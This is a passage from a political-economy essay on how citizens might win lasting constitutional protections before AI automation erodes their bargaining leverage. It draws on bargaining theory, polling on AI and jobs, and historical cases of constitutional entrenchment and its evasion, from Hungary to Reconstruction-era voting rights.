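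*Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* (Dower, Finkel and colleagues, 2017) comes closer to testing that. In 1864, Tsar Alexander II created elected local assemblies that could raise taxes and pay for schools and health care. His officials fixed in advance how many seats peasants would have in each of 365 districts. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, peasants who rebelled often should have received fewer seats, because promises would have been enough for them, while most other theories predict that they should have received more.

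The researchers measured the share of years from 1851 to 1863 in which each district had any recorded unrest. In a simple comparison, peasants' share of seats differs by only about one percentage point between a fairly calm district and a fairly restless one. Because the records are patchy, the researchers repeated the comparison using only the variation in unrest predicted by how common serfdom had been. On this estimate, peasants' share falls from 48.3 per cent in the calmer district to 38.5 per cent in the more restless one. Using religious divisions in place of serfdom gave a similar but less certain estimate.

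Dower and colleagues then checked whether commitment explained the pattern. If it did, unrest should have done more to bring peasants schools in districts without assemblies, where the government had given them no formal power and would have had to keep buying them off. They found the reverse for rural schools built between 1860 and 1880, and they call the two results together a puzzle that no existing model explains. A simpler explanation for the seats is that officials kept power away from peasants they feared. In one turbulent district, officials gave the gentry more seats than there were nobles eligible to fill them.

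Treisman (2020), in *Democracy by Mistake*, doubts that rulers usually choose democracy as part of a calculated bargain, and argues that many lost power through their own errors. If he is right, citizens cannot count on a far-sighted ruler to offer them lasting rights to avoid trouble, and may have to take advantage of a ruler's mistakes while rulers still depend on them.

The tests therefore give stronger support to the claim that threats can win people the vote than to Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation for it. The case for preferring lasting rules to promises holds regardless of that history, as long as a ruler will later gain by breaking his word and citizens will then be unable to punish him.

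### Bargaining with a ruler who is getting stronger

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the poor can lose their chance this year and get another one later, but citizens facing automation may have leverage that only declines. Political scientists have studied this situation mostly in connection with war. James Fearon argued in 1995 that a declining state may attack a rising one even when both would prefer a deal, because the rising state cannot credibly promise not to use its future strength. Robert Powell later generalized the argument and showed that bargaining breaks down when power shifts so fast that the declining side is about to lose more than the rising side can give it now.

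Suppose a revolt is worth 50 to citizens this year and nothing next year. The ruler can pay them at most 10, so no payment will satisfy them, and only a lasting rule can prevent a revolt.

Now suppose citizens' leverage declines slowly, so that a revolt is worth 50 this year and 45 next year. If they wait, they keep a threat worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 to them today. The ruler can afford to pay them the other 9.5, which makes waiting as good as revolting. If the value of a revolt keeps falling by a tenth each year, so do his payments. Revolting is never better than waiting, so citizens eventually lose both their leverage and the payments without having gained a lasting rule.

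Slow automation gives citizens more time to organize, but it also lets a ruler buy them off one year at a time. A fast and obvious decline in their leverage gives them a stronger reason to demand permanent protections, provided they notice it in time.

Uncertainty about when citizens will lose their leverage has a similar effect. If there is a 10 per cent chance each year that they lose it for good, a promise to pay them until then is worth about 53, slightly more than a revolt would be. They can therefore reasonably accept the promise every year until they lose their leverage and are left with nothing.

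The ruler gains from delay. If he expects citizens to lose their leverage after three more years, paying them for those years costs him 10 + 9 + 8.1, or about 27, whereas a lasting vote would cost him 100. He therefore has good reason to set up a commission, extend a temporary benefit, and agree in principle to a constitutional amendment while leaving its details for further study. Citizens should want the binding part first, while refusing to cooperate would still hurt him. Delay is less attractive to him if it might provoke a revolt in which he would lose everything, or if he might be overthrown and need the same protections himself.

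This assumes that the ruler makes the offers and citizens can only accept or revolt. People in a working democracy are in a better position because they can elect a government that will pass the lasting rule. They still need to do so before their votes lose their effect.

Citizens could also bargain to keep some of their leverage. A ruler might agree to keep human police and soldiers, so that citizens could go on believing his promises. He would gain by breaking this agreement too, but he would first have to buy and test many machines, and citizens who spotted them early could still strike.

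## Why the public may not use the window

To win lasting protections while rulers still need the public, citizens have to organize before most of them have lost anything. Polls suggest that many people already worry about AI, but there are several reasons to expect them to wait.

### Reasons to wait

Suppose a lasting guarantee would be worth $100,000 to each of 200 million adults, and that one person could raise the chance of winning it by one in a million by giving up her evenings for a year. Her effort would be worth $20 million to the country but only ten cents to her. If the guarantee is won, she gets it whether or not she helped, so she may well leave the work to others. AI companies face this problem much less, because they are few and each has billions at stake.

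People sometimes overcome it when they can see that they share a grievance. *Reclaiming Worker Power in the Age of AI* (Levine, 2026) describes a boycott that Jewish women on New York's Lower East Side started in 1902, after the price of kosher meat rose from 12 to 18 cents a pound. About 20,000 people joined, and within weeks the price fell to 14 cents. Levine, who works for the city's consumer and worker protection department, points out that everyone could see the same price rise. If an app quotes each customer a different price, or offers each courier a different rate, they can't easily tell that they share a grievance.

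People also don't know how long they have. Forecasts of when AI could replace most workers differ by about twenty years. Campaigners who start too early look foolish when nothing happens, but if they wait too long, they have nothing left to bargain with.

If wages rise before they collapse, as some economic models predict, people would have the least to complain about just before they lost their leverage. But *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* predicts a real backlash once US unemployment rises by two percentage points and people blame AI, though it calls the threshold a guess. It cites estimates that the president's party loses about one point of the vote for each extra point of unemployment, and research suggesting that people vote partly on how their neighbours are doing. Even at 7 per cent unemployment, 93 per cent of the labour force would still have jobs, so if the guess is right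 and AI removes jobs gradually, the public would get angry while it still had most of its leverage.

Early losses from automation may not show up as unemployment. *Automation, Digitalization, and Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (Gallego and Kurer, 2022) reviews research on earlier waves of automation. In one US study, six in ten of the workers who lost their jobs to robots left the labour force, and the unemployment rate doesn't count people who have stopped looking for work. In Germany, when employers brought in robots, existing workers kept their jobs but lost some wages, and employers stopped hiring younger people for those jobs.

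Rulers could use this pattern to divide a movement cheaply. Where US unions were strong, workers in routine jobs kept their earnings but the share of such jobs fell faster, which Gallego and Kurer interpret as unions protecting current workers' pay at the expense of new jobs. A government could likewise guarantee the jobs of today's dockers and train drivers until they retire. The campaign would lose its best-organized members, and the young people left in it could not strike because they would have no jobs.

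Opponents can also stall. In the earlier worked example, delaying for three years until citizens' leverage ended saved the ruler about 73, even after what he paid them in the meantime, so he would gain by spending anything up to that amount on lobbying and lawsuits to cause the delay. In Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning*, Lauren McFerran, who runs the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the largest US union federation, blames "massive lobbying budgets" for slow progress in Congress. She is hardly neutral, and Congress is slow on most things, but opponents do have an incentive to delay.

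### What people expect

When Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, 64 per cent feared that AI would cause job losses, the most common fear in every state. NationofChange's *Two-thirds of US workers expect AI to make their jobs worse* (2026) reports a June Ipsos poll in which only 6 per cent of workers expected workers to benefit most. Yet *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* reports that when Fox News asked Americans in April 2026 to name the country's most important issue in their own words, at most 1 per cent named AI.

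One reason may be that people fear for the economy more than for themselves. Arntz, Blesse and Doerrenberg (2024) found that a majority of people in the United States and Germany saw automation and digital technology as a major threat to overall employment, but only a quarter worried about their own prospects.

The public also expects AI to improve more slowly than its developers do. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,980 US adults with 1,334 Anthropic employees in August 2026. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91 per cent of the employees expected it to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of the public. Over half of the employees thought AI would be able to do at least 80 per cent of their current work by then, compared with 5 per cent of US workers.

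In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. So the public seems to differ from Anthropic's employees mostly in expecting less capable AI, rather than in how it thinks AI will affect employment. The employees may be wrong, since people who join an AI company tend to believe in AI and many of them do work that AI is unusually good at. But people who expected less of AI have mostly been wrong about its recent progress. If the employees are right, the public will change its mind within about four years, after watching AI do people's jobs, and may then have little time left to bargain.

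### Whether warnings help

Warning people about automation may not change their minds sooner. Baobao Zhang's *No Rage Against the Machines* (2019) tested a version of this approach in three experiments. Raising awareness of automation did not reduce opposition to globalization or increase support for policies that prepare workers for disruption, according to a summary by the Berkman Klein Center (2019). Axios' *Automation, immigration and fear* (2019) adds that people kept their views on trade and immigration even after seeing evidence that automation threatened far more jobs.

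Anil Menon and Zhang later tested whether a closer deadline would make a difference, in *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025). They assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to a forecast that AI would cause job losses by 2026, 2030 or 2060. Nearer dates generally did not make people more worried, or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the forecasts increased worry about unemployment but did not change people's policy preferences. This discouraging result is the most directly relevant one for anyone hoping to rouse the public with short timelines.

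There is some evidence on the other side. In *The Impact of Fear of Automation*, Golin and Rauh told US workers how likely people in their occupation were to lose their jobs, and this changed how much taxation and government support the workers wanted. Workers who were more afraid of automation were also more likely to say they intended to join a union. People may care more about a threat to their own job than about a forecast for the economy.

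Surveys that compare workers in more and less exposed jobs are just as mixed. In one study of eight countries that Gallego and Kurer review, workers who thought a machine might take their job wanted more spending on unemployment benefits but not on pensions. Several studies of European data found no link between exposure and support for a basic income. There is stronger evidence of a link to voting. People who lose out to automation disproportionately support right-wing populist parties, which campaign on trade and immigration and rarely mention technology. Gallego and Kurer suggest that foreigners are easier to blame than a gradual change in how offices and factories work, and that tariffs and border controls look like obvious remedies. Even very angry displaced workers could therefore use their leverage to make demands that do nothing to protect them from AI.

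*Technological Risk and Policy Preferences* (Gallego, Kuo and colleagues, 2022) found that workers in Spain who worried about technology wanted the government to slow it down, but showed little extra demand for compensation. That preference is useful because slower automation would keep the window open for longer.

Even people who want the government to act may do very little about it. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Among those who had read no political message, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene on AI and automation. Across the whole sample, almost 43 per cent said they would sign a petition, and about 3 per cent did. The link to the petition was on the survey's last screen, so some of the others may have been tired of answering questions.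 Still, 3 per cent would amount to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, by the paper's estimate.

The researchers also showed some people a speech by an invented politician. A pessimistic speech raised the share who wanted intervention by 6.7 percentage points but did not make people more willing to sign. An optimistic speech reduced willingness to sign by 3 points, and a balanced one by 3.5. In a smaller follow-up survey about two months later, the speeches' effects on policy views had disappeared. Battiston and colleagues think these results help explain why parties have avoided the subject. Talking about it wins parties few active supporters, and they cannot yet tell which voters will gain or lose from AI.

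The experiments make it doubtful that warnings alone will produce a movement, but they are much weaker evidence of how people will behave once the job losses start. Reading a paragraph about automation affects people less than watching a colleague lose her job to it, and most of this research predates the AI systems of 2026.

### What people demanded in 2026

Some workers are already bargaining over AI. The NewsGuild, a journalists' union, has 85 to 90 contracts with AI clauses, according to Axios. Its members at Politico took management to arbitration over error-prone AI reporting tools that the company had introduced without the union's permission, and management dismantled the tools. Staff at ZeniMax, a Microsoft-owned video game company, won a clause requiring AI to support workers rather than replace them.

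These clauses restrain employers, but they mostly protect people who already have the job, and a union has to win them again each time the contract runs out. They also cover few people. Unions represented 11.2 per cent of US workers in 2025, but only 4.4 per cent in computer occupations and 1.1 per cent in finance. Programmers are among the workers most exposed to AI, so many of the people with the earliest reason to bargain have no union.

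*Strike while AI is hot*, from the British think tank IPPR, proposes giving unions new bargaining rights over AI, putting workers on company boards and using a levy to fund organizations that represent workers. This would be more durable, because those organizations could keep making demands after any one agreement expired. But much of their power would still come from employees, so a company that needed hardly any employees could largely ignore them.

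Opponents of data centres have a different kind of leverage, because AI companies need land, electricity and permits whether or not they need workers. Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt construction nationwide until "strong national safeguards" exist. Many local opponents may object more to a huge building nearby than to AI. They could still help delay automation, but they might settle for cheaper electricity or a different site. Their leverage also shrinks with each data centre that companies finish.

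AI has become an issue in election campaigns but does not yet dominate them. Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine, said in May that he would support "anything" that slowed the building of data centres. But *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* found that most bills about work in a database of three years of state bills dealt with surveillance of employees or automated hiring and firing. At that time, no state or federal bill addressed job displacement on the scale that AI companies were predicting.

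Axios reports that Congress has made little progress on AI at work. McFerran's institute backs several bills, including the No Robot Bosses Act and the Stop Spying Bosses Act. Judging by their titles, these two deal with how employers treat their staff, so they would do little for people whom AI had already replaced. They would also be ordinary laws, which a later Congress could repeal.

When pollsters ask about economic remedies, people mostly favour immediate relief. In the poll of working-class voters that Common Dreams describes, 69 per cent supported taxing large companies that replace workers with AI to pay for an unemployment fund, and this was the least popular idea in the poll. *AI could destroy the labor market* (Bruenig, 2026) cites a poll in which 54 per cent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by creating well-paid jobs, and only 17 per cent preferred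 direct income support. Jobs might preserve some leverage if the state could not do without them, but jobs invented to keep people busy would not, because the government would lose nothing if the workers went on strike.

A lasting rule might be easier to win if it costs nothing until people need it. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggests committing AI companies now to share their profits and compensate workers if measured unemployment reaches a set level. People who expect little disruption could agree to this because they would expect the companies never to have to pay. The choice of measure would matter a great deal, since unemployment figures exclude people who have given up looking for work. If AI advanced quickly, the payments would fall due just as citizens were losing the means to enforce them.

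## Constitutional entrenchment and how rulers get round it

If the public acted in time, it would probably want its gains written into the constitution, such as the duty to meet basic needs that Drago and Laine propose. A ruler who wanted to stop honouring that duty would first have to do something conspicuous. The difficulty of doing so would depend on the amendment rules and on who was left to insist that he follow them.

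### Making a clause hard to change

Article 20 of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, provides that all state authority comes from the people, who exercise it through elections. A government with a majority of one could repeal an ordinary law, but amending the Basic Law takes two thirds of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, and two thirds of the votes in the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments. Just over a third of either chamber can block an amendment.

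Some countries, such as Ireland, also require a referendum, so a ruler has to persuade voters as well as politicians. Germany instead has an eternity clause, a provision that declares another provision unamendable. Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. Even a unanimous parliament could not lawfully abolish elections. But the clause leaves the details of these principles open, so parliament can change the voting system, and it could presumably cut benefits a long way before it violated Article 20's principle of a "social" state.

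In Germany, the Constitutional Court decides whether an amendment violates the clause that puts some constitutional principles beyond amendment. In 1970 it upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that allowed secret surveillance with no appeal to the courts. Landau, Dixon and Roznai (2019) note in *From an unconstitutional constitutional amendment to an unconstitutional constitution* that the court has never declared a constitutional provision unconstitutional. This may be because the clause has deterred bad amendments or because the judges read it narrowly.

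India's constitution has no eternity clause, so its Supreme Court in effect created one. In 1973 it ruled by seven votes to six that parliament could amend any article but could not destroy the constitution's "basic structure", and judges have worked out case by case what that includes. Two years later they used the doctrine to strike down part of an amendment that shielded Prime Minister Indira Gandhi's own election from the courts. By then she had declared an emergency and jailed her opponents, and the court did little to stop her. Her rule ended when she lost the 1977 election to the Janata Party, which then amended the constitution to restore the courts' role, as Dixon and Landau (2022) recount in *Healing Liberal Democracies*.

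### Replacing the constitution, capturing the court, ignoring the clause

Limits on amendments generally don't cover writing a whole new constitution. Germany's Basic Law lapses under its Article 146 once the German people freely adopt a new constitution. In Venezuela in 1999, Hugo Chávez held a referendum on calling a constituent assembly, although the existing constitution had no procedure for one. The Supreme Court let him go ahead. His supporters dominated the assembly, which curbed the sitting congress and wrote a new constitution.

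Hungary's constitution once required parliament to agree by a four-fifths vote on how to draft a new constitution before drafting could begin. But parliament could delete that requirement by an ordinary two-thirds amendment. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in 2010, deleted the requirement, and passed a new constitution the next year without the opposition's support.

South Africa had more success. Its interim constitution of 1993 contained 34 principles that the final constitution had to follow, and in 1996 the new Constitutional Court sent the draft back because parts of it violated them. In *Constraining Constitutional Change*, which also covers Venezuela and Bolivia, Landau and Dixon (2015) conclude that such limits can work, but only under demanding political conditions.

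A ruler who controls the court may not need a new constitution to get round an entrenched clause. Honduras's 1982 constitution had one of the strictest such clauses ever written. It barred anyone who had been president from holding the office again, made this ban unamendable, and removed from office any official who proposed changing it. The criminal code added five to ten years in prison for promoting re-election. In 2009 soldiers flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country after he tried to hold a poll on convening a constituent assembly, which his opponents saw as a first step towards re-election.

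Three years later the Honduran congress, led by Juan Orlando Hernández, dismissed four of the five judges in the Supreme Court's constitutional chamber. Hernández became president of the country in 2014, and in April 2015 the chamber set aside both the ban and the penalties for trying to change it. As Landau and colleagues point out, these provisions came from the original constitution, not from a later amendment. The judges reasoned that all the constitution's provisions had equal rank and that they could disapply one to keep the text coherent. The ban was still unamended when Hernández won a second term in 2017, in an election that the head of the Organization of American States said Honduras should hold again.

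El Salvador's constitution also made alternation in the presidency unamendable. In May 2021, a new assembly controlled by President Nayib Bukele's party dismissed all five judges of the constitutional chamber on its first day. Their replacements ruled in September that he could stand for a second consecutive term, and he won it easily in 2024. Amendments still needed the approval of two successive assemblies, so voters had an election in between to object. In January 2025 the assembly ratified a change that let a single assembly amend the constitution by a three-quarters vote. That July the assembly abolished the limit on re-election and extended the presidential term to six years, in one day, by 57 votes to 3. Bukele was very popular because he had crushed the country's gangs, so he might have won a referendum on the same changes.

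Rulers sometimes ignore an entrenched clause. In May 2009 Niger's Constitutional Court ruled against a referendum that would have kept President Mamadou Tandja in office beyond an unamendable term limit. He dissolved the court and held a referendum anyway, and soldiers overthrew him six months later. Rulers can also act less openly by leaving the text unchanged and no longer applying it, as Southern US states did with the Fifteenth Amendment's ban on racial discrimination in voting.

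### Whether a brake helps

In *Abusive Constitutionalism*, Landau (2013) named the general pattern of using legal constitutional change to make a state less democratic. He argues that would-be autocrats turned to this method because military coups had fallen out of favour. They amend or replace the constitution to make themselves hard to remove, and they pack or disable the courts. Elections continue, so the country does not become a full dictatorship.

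Landau thinks the standard legal defences are weak. Germany can ban parties that threaten democracy, but such a power is hard to use against a leader who campaigned as a democrat and won. Courts can strike down amendments, but a ruler can write a new constitution or appoint new judges. A captured court can also do active harm, as when Cambodia's Supreme Court dissolved the main opposition party in 2017.

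Yaniv Roznai, who wrote the Honduras article with Landau and Dixon, is more favourable to unamendable clauses. In his book *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), he argues that the people delegate to parliament the power to amend the constitution, and can keep part of that power for themselves. On this view, an unamendable clause stops parliament from making a change alone, but the people can still make it by adopting a new constitution. That takes longer and happens in public, which gives opponents more time.

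The delay itself has some value to citizens. In the earlier worked example, the vote brought them 10 a year and a successful revolt was worth 50. If the ruler needed seven years to get rid of the vote, citizens would receive benefits worth about 52 after discounting, so even a clause with no chance of lasting would be worth more to them than revolt.

Delay also usually helps opponents because something may change in the meantime. The ruler may lose an election or face a general strike. Citizens who have lost their leverage for good can hope for much less. A ruler with automated police could wait for a second assembly or hold the required referendum, and he would lose little by the delay beyond the payments. An unamendable clause is therefore most useful while citizens still have leverage, because a ruler who tries to remove it then shows what he intends while they can still punish him.

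### How long constitutions and term limits hold

*The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2009) uses data on national constitutions since 1789 to estimate what raised or lowered a constitution's risk of ending in a given year. Half of them ended within about 19 years. Constitutions lasted longer if they were detailed, if many groups took part in drafting them and, up to a point, if they were easy to amend. A government that can't amend away an obstacle has more reason to discard the whole document, so too much entrenchment could shorten a constitution's life. The link between ease of amendment and survival is only a correlation, though, and stable countries may be better at both amending and keeping their constitutions.

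If constitutions ended at that rate and every new one dropped the protection, the vote in the worked example would be worth about 76 to citizens instead of 100, which is still far more than a promise would be worth. But the 19-year figure comes from two centuries in which nearly every ruler needed soldiers and taxpayers, so it may overstate how long constitutions would last in an automated state.

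Term limits are a good test of entrenchment because they are clear and a president who wants to stay has an obvious motive to break them. For *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion*, Versteeg, Horley and colleagues (2020) looked at 234 occasions between 2000 and 2018 when a president's final permitted term was due to end, in 106 countries. About a third of the presidents who reached that point tried to stay, or about half once the strongest democracies are left out. None of them openly ignored the constitution. They used these methods:

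| Main method | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the constitution | 40 | 25 |
| Have judges reinterpret the limit | 6 | 5 |
| Install a successor they could control | 6 | 2 |
| Adopt a new constitution and restart the count | 5 | 5 |
| Delay the election | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 60 | 40 |

The last column doesn't show which method works best. All 16 presidents who tried to abolish the limit by amendment succeeded, while 11 of the 15 who asked for extra terms failed. Versteeg and colleagues think the powerful presidents tried to abolish the limit, instead of asking for extra terms, because they knew they would succeed. Failed attempts are also harder to identify than successful ones, since a president may suggest the idea and then drop it.

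Colombia's Constitutional Court, which blocked a third term for Álvaro Uribe in 2010, was the only court that stopped a president from evading term limits. Courts helped the president stay in 30 per cent of the successful attempts. Popular resistance defeated most of the attempts that failed, and in Paraguay and Burkina Faso protesters set fire to the parliament building. If term limits usually hold because of protest, they would be much weaker against a ruler who could use machines to clear the streets.

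Still, about two thirds of the presidents who reached their limit left without trying to evade it. Some may have wanted to stay but expected to fail. Dixon and Landau (2020) argue in *Constitutional End Games* that would-be authoritarians obey a limit more readily if it only makes them sit out a term, because they can hope to come back. That fits the worked example, in which a smaller guarantee could outlast a larger one.

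### Groups that expected to lose power

Citizens during the window are in a similar position to a governing party that expects to lose the next election. Both can still help write the rules but may soon have to live under rules that others write. A good deal of evidence shows what governing groups do in that position.

Tom Ginsburg's *Judicial Review in New Democracies* (2003) explains strong constitutional courts as a kind of insurance. A party that may soon be in opposition wants somewhere to challenge the next government, while one that expects to stay in power has little reason to create a court that can overrule it. Ginsburg found this pattern when he compared new democracies in Asia. South Korea's parties were evenly matched when they negotiated their constitution, and they created a powerful court that was easy to petition. In Taiwan, where one party dominated, the court was more constrained.

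This insurance argument explains why losers want a court better than it explains why winners obey one. One reason winners obey is that they may lose later and need the same protection. A ruler who no longer needed people and did not expect to lose power would not have that reason. Citizens could therefore secure a court while rulers still depend on them, and later find that nobody in power has a reason to obey it.

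Michael Albertus and Victor Menaldo found in *Authoritarianism and the Elite Origins of Democracy* (2018) that more than two thirds of the countries that democratized after the Second World War did so under a constitution written by the outgoing dictatorship. Those democracies redistributed less than democracies that wrote their own constitutions, and their former dictators were less likely to end up in prison, in exile or dead.

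This is the most encouraging evidence for people who hope to entrench protections before they lose power. But a regime strong enough to dictate the constitution may also have been strong enough to protect its members without one. Landowners kept their land, for instance, and generals often kept their commands. It is therefore hard to tell from the data how much protection came from the clause and how much came from the power these groups retained.

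Augusto Pinochet's dictatorship in Chile wrote the 1980 constitution and had it approved in a plebiscite held without voter rolls. When elected government returned in 1990, nine of the 47 senators were appointees, and an electoral system with two seats per district could give the second-placed coalition half the seats for little more than a third of the votes. Major changes needed large majorities. With the appointees' votes, the right could block reforms in the Senate for most of the 1990s despite losing the elections.

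Pinochet also remained commander of the army until 1998, and the elected president could not dismiss him. Parliament abolished the appointed senators in 2005 and replaced the electoral system in 2015. The rules that most directly favoured the old regime therefore lasted 15 to 25 years, and parliament began removing them only after Pinochet had left the army. The rest of the constitution has been harder to replace. Chileans voted down new drafts in 2022 and 2023, both of which divided the country, so the amended constitution of 1980 is still in force.

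Germany, a working democracy, had a powerful Constitutional Court but set many of the rules for how it worked in ordinary law. A future government could have changed them with a simple majority, much as Poland's ruling party used ordinary laws to remake the judiciary because it lacked the votes to amend the constitution. In December 2024 the Bundestag voted by 600 to 69 to put the court's 16 judges, their single 12-year terms and the binding force of their rulings into the Basic Law. The parties left out the rule that judges need a two-thirds majority to be elected, partly because a hostile minority could use it to block appointments.

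The mainstream parties acted just in time. In the election two months later, the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats and Greens won 413 of 630 seats, seven short of two thirds, so the same amendment would have needed votes from the Left or the far-right Alternative for Germany. The parties knew the election date and could read the polls, and they gave up almost nothing because none of them wanted to attack the court. Citizens facing automation don't have a known deadline, and the protections they want would require rulers to give up much more. Germany's amendment is also untested, since no government hostile to the court has yet taken office.

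### Hungary's cardinal laws

Rulers can entrench their own position too. After 2010 Fidesz greatly expanded the use of cardinal laws, which parliament can change only by a two-thirds vote. According to Gizińska's *Amending Hungary's Constitution to dismantle Fidesz's grip on power* (2026), the constitution required such laws in about 35 areas, from family policy to taxation. Fidesz also gave its appointees long terms in the courts and oversight bodies. According to the headline of Molnár's *Orbán meg akarta kötni a következő tíz kormány kezét* (2026), Orbán wanted to tie the hands of the next ten governments.

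In the end, Orbán did not tie the hands of any later government. In April 2026 Péter Magyar's Tisza party won 54 per cent of the vote and 70 per cent of the seats. In *Magyar's Constitutional Moment*, Sadurski (2026) points out that Fidesz had won 67.8 per cent of the seats with the same share of the vote in 2022. The electoral system favoured the winner so heavily that a party could reach the two-thirds threshold with little more than half the vote. In a proportional system, Tisza would have fallen well short of two thirds, and the cardinal laws could have obstructed it for years.

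On 13 July, Hungary's parliament passed the constitution's 17th amendment by 139 votes to 6, with Fidesz boycotting the session (bne IntelliNews, *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok*, 2026). The amendment ended the requirement for cardinal laws on taxation, public finances and farmland, but kept it for election law and the working of the Constitutional Court. It also removed President Tamás Sulyok in a single sentence and, through an age limit, ended the terms of four of the court's 15 judges. Sulyok could have delayed the amendment by asking the court to review it, and *The constitutional amendment went through without legal problems* (Racz, 2026) describes his decision to sign as somewhat unexpected.

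Even people who wanted Fidesz's system gone were uneasy. In *Temporary fixes and long-term commitments*, Fazekas, Kádár and Novoszádek (2026), lawyers at the human rights group the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, accept that removing Sulyok could be justified. But the public had only five days to comment, and the government barely explained its reasons. They object most to a new 12-year limit on serving in parliament, which will stop 22 of Fidesz's 52 current members from standing again. Any later government with two thirds of the seats could use the same methods against Tisza's appointees.

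Dixon and Landau noted in 2022 that making a constitution hard to abuse can also make it hard to repair. Hungary's flexible constitution was easy to abuse in 2010 but also easy to repair in 2026. Such flexibility has some value if voters can still remove a bad government. Citizens who expect their votes to stop mattering have more reason to want rigid rules, but those rules would protect a ruler just as well if he rewrote the constitution first.

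By December 2026 Magyar's government was preparing a new constitution. He has promised wide consultation, and the government has said it wants to end the process with a referendum. The pro-Fidesz newspaper Magyar Nemzet argues in *Az ellenzék tehet keresztbe Magyar Péter alkotmányozási terveinek* (2026) that nothing guarantees the consultation and that a referendum could easily be invalid under the current rules. Fazekas and colleagues note that Tisza's two-thirds majority could adopt the new constitution on its own, so neither step is legally required.

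## Black suffrage after Reconstruction

The Fifteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1870, forbids the states to deny citizens the vote because of their race. It is still in force, and repealing it would take two thirds of both houses of Congress and three quarters of the states. Yet by the early 1900s hardly any Black people could vote in the South, and most still couldn't in the early 1960s. Southern states were able to keep them from voting without repealing the amendment because the people who had enforced it stopped doing so.

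### The army and the Republican Party

When the Civil War ended in 1865, four million people came out of slavery, most of them in states that white Southerners still governed. In 1867 Congress put ten of those states under military rule. They had to write new constitutions and let Black men vote before they could send members to Congress again. The period of federal intervention, known as Reconstruction, lasted until 1877.

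The policy depended on soldiers. About 20,000 occupied the ten states at first (Frieden, Grossman and Lowery, 2026, *Was freedom road a dead end?*), or roughly one for every 200 freed people.

The Republicans who ran Congress also needed Black votes. Before the war, the Constitution counted an enslaved person as three fifths of a person when allotting seats in the House of Representatives. Freed people counted in full, so the defeated South would gain seats, and without Black voters nearly all of them would go to Democrats. In 1868 the Republican Ulysses Grant won the popular vote for president by about 300,000, and Black men probably cast more votes than that.

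Some 180,000 Black men had fought for the Union, about a tenth of its army. Their service made their claim to the vote hard to dismiss, and many veterans became local officials. But most had left the army by 1867, so they could no longer threaten to withhold that service.

More than 700,000 Black men registered to vote in the ten states in 1867. They made up a majority of voters in five states, according to Macmillan's *Black Political Participation and Economic Opportunities*. About 2,000 Black people held public office during Reconstruction, according to W. W. Norton's *Radical Reconstruction in the South*, and sixteen sat in Congress. South Carolina was the only state where Black members formed a majority of the legislature.

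### How Black Southerners lost the vote

The Ku Klux Klan began murdering and beating Republican voters almost at once. Congress responded in 1870 and 1871 with the Enforcement Acts, which let federal officials police elections and prosecute the Klan. By 1872 those officials had largely suppressed it. Then the federal effort shrank. Broadstreet's *Sustaining Democracy with Force* counts roughly 200 army posts in the South in 1871 and 70 in 1876. Armed white groups attacked voters openly, and in 1876 the Supreme Court overturned convictions from a massacre of Black men in Colfax, Louisiana. After a disputed presidential election that year, the Republican Rutherford Hayes took office and withdrew the last soldiers guarding Republican state governments.

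Black men continued to vote after 1877. *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South* (Naidu, 2012) cites figures that put turnout among eligible Black men in 1876 at 75 per cent in Louisiana and 78 per cent in South Carolina. Turnout fell during the 1880s as Democrats used fraud, threats and gerrymandering (drawing districts to favour one side). But Republicans and independents still won between a third and half of the vote in elections for governor, and federal prosecutors continued to bring cases over election crimes. Democrats had to worry that some white faction would defeat them by allying with Black voters.

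Republicans tried once more to protect these voters, with a federal elections bill. *The Lodge Federal Elections Bill*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, describes how the party had campaigned in 1888 on restoring honest elections in the South. The bill would have let federal courts appoint supervisors for congressional elections when local voters asked for them. It passed the House in July 1890, but Western Republicans who cared more about silver money helped Democrats shelve it in the Senate the following January. Democrats repealed much of the Enforcement Acts in 1894. By then Republicans needed the South less, because six new Western states had given them more senators. In 1896 they won the presidency without carrying any former Confederate state.

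Mississippi wrote its new constitution in 1890, while the elections bill was still in the Senate. The constitution required voters to pay a $2 poll tax and either read a section of the state constitution or explain it to an official's satisfaction. South Carolina followed in 1895, Louisiana in 1898, North Carolina in 1900, Alabama in 1901 and Virginia in 1902. South Carolina's convention approved the text by 116 votes to 7, and only two white delegates joined the five Black delegates in opposing it, according to the congressional history *The Negroes’ Temporary Farewell*.

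These rules didn't mention race, so they did not openly break the Fifteenth Amendment. In 1869 the Senate had passed a broader version of the amendment that would also have banned property and education tests, but Congress settled for the narrower text. The broader wording would have made literacy tests much harder to defend, though it would have done little to stop ballot-box stuffing.

Louisiana required voters to be literate or own property, but exempted men who could vote on 1 January 1867, along with their sons and grandsons. Black men in the state could not yet vote on that date. The number of Black voters on Louisiana's rolls fell from about 130,000 at the beginning of 1897 to about 5,300 by 1900 and about 1,300 by 1904. White registration also fell by about a quarter between 1897 and 1900.

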